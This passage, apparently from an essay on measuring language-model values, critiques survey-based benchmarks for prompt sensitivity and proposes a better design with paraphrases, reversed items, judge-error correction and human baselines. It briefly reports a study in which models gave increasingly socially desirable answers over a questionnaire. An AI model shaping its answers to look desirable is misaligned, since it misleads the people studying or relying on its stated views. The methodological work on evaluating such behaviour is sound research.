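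Khan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with stable values, because they used large models and made only small changes to the prompts. They asked 180 questions from international surveys, reversed the order of the answer scale, and had models reply with either a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the averages of 15 countries. In the test with application letters, which used a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences about long-term and short-term thinking, but only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy.

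One weakness of the comparison with countries is that a national average combines many people's answers, so it varies less than one person's answers do. People are also sensitive to the order of options. A fairer baseline would be how much reversing the scale shifts individual people's answers, which the study doesn't measure.

The evidence suggests that many models have a stable general direction and give stable answers to some questions, but it does not justify assuming that any single survey answer would stay the same if the format changed. The general direction may be enough for comparing the politics of two models, but predicting how a thousand instances will respond to one order requires a stable response to that particular order.

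### A design that avoids these faults

A better benchmark would start with a published rule for choosing items, so that its authors couldn't fill it with easy ones. It would include questions that people disagree on and report the results separately from those for questions that nearly everyone agrees on. Each item would have a reversed version, and people would check that the two are opposites and that all paraphrases keep the meaning.

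Every paraphrase would get several samples, to separate wording effects from sampling noise. With 100 items, a reversed version of each, four paraphrases, two option orders and five samples, a model would give 8,000 answers. Braun paid $12.38 for about 38,000 short answers from GPT-4o, and at that rate 8,000 would cost less than $3. Long answers cost more, and checking 800 wordings by hand would probably be the largest expense.

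Each answer should come from a fresh conversation. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave increasingly desirable answers as they went through a questionnaire, with shifts of up to 1.2 standard deviations. The temperature should match the one users get. The benchmark should offer a neutral option in one version and force a choice in another, and collect some answers as free text of the length users would request.

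For free text, the researchers have to measure the judge's error rate on answers that people have labeled, including hedged ones. A hundred labeled answers are too few. One mistake in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5 percent. If the judge mislabels a share e of answers at random, and there are only two stances, it creates or removes a disagreement in a share f = 2e(1 − e) of pairs. The true rate of disagreement between two answers, d, then follows from the observed rate, d_obs:

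d = (d_obs − f) / (1 − 2f).

With an error rate of 3 percent, an observed disagreement rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true disagreement rate of about 16 percent. The correction fails if the errors aren't random. A judge that always labels a certain kind of hedged yes as a no will make the same error on similar answers, which can hide real disagreement or add false disagreement.

A human baseline requires people to answer the same questions as the model in the same formats, including the reversed ones. Jung and colleagues did this for reworded items. Some participants should also answer identical questions again after a few weeks, so that researchers can separate the effect of wording from ordinary changes in people's answers. To make the comparison fair, they should score single samples from the model rather than its probabilities.

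Researchers should publish the number of answers of each kind for every item, paraphrase and option order, counting neutral answers, refusals and invalid replies separately. Readers could then calculate any of the metrics and see which items cause a low score. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods before they see any results, and that others try to overturn the findings by changing the design. Without these safeguards, a team that tries ten formats can publish the one that supports its view.

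A result applies only to situations like those in the test. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make local claims about a particular use rather than global claims about what a model values. For example, a test of whether instances of a model would resist an unlawful order would need items that resemble the orders an instance would receive, which might arrive as one routine task among many and without a list of options.
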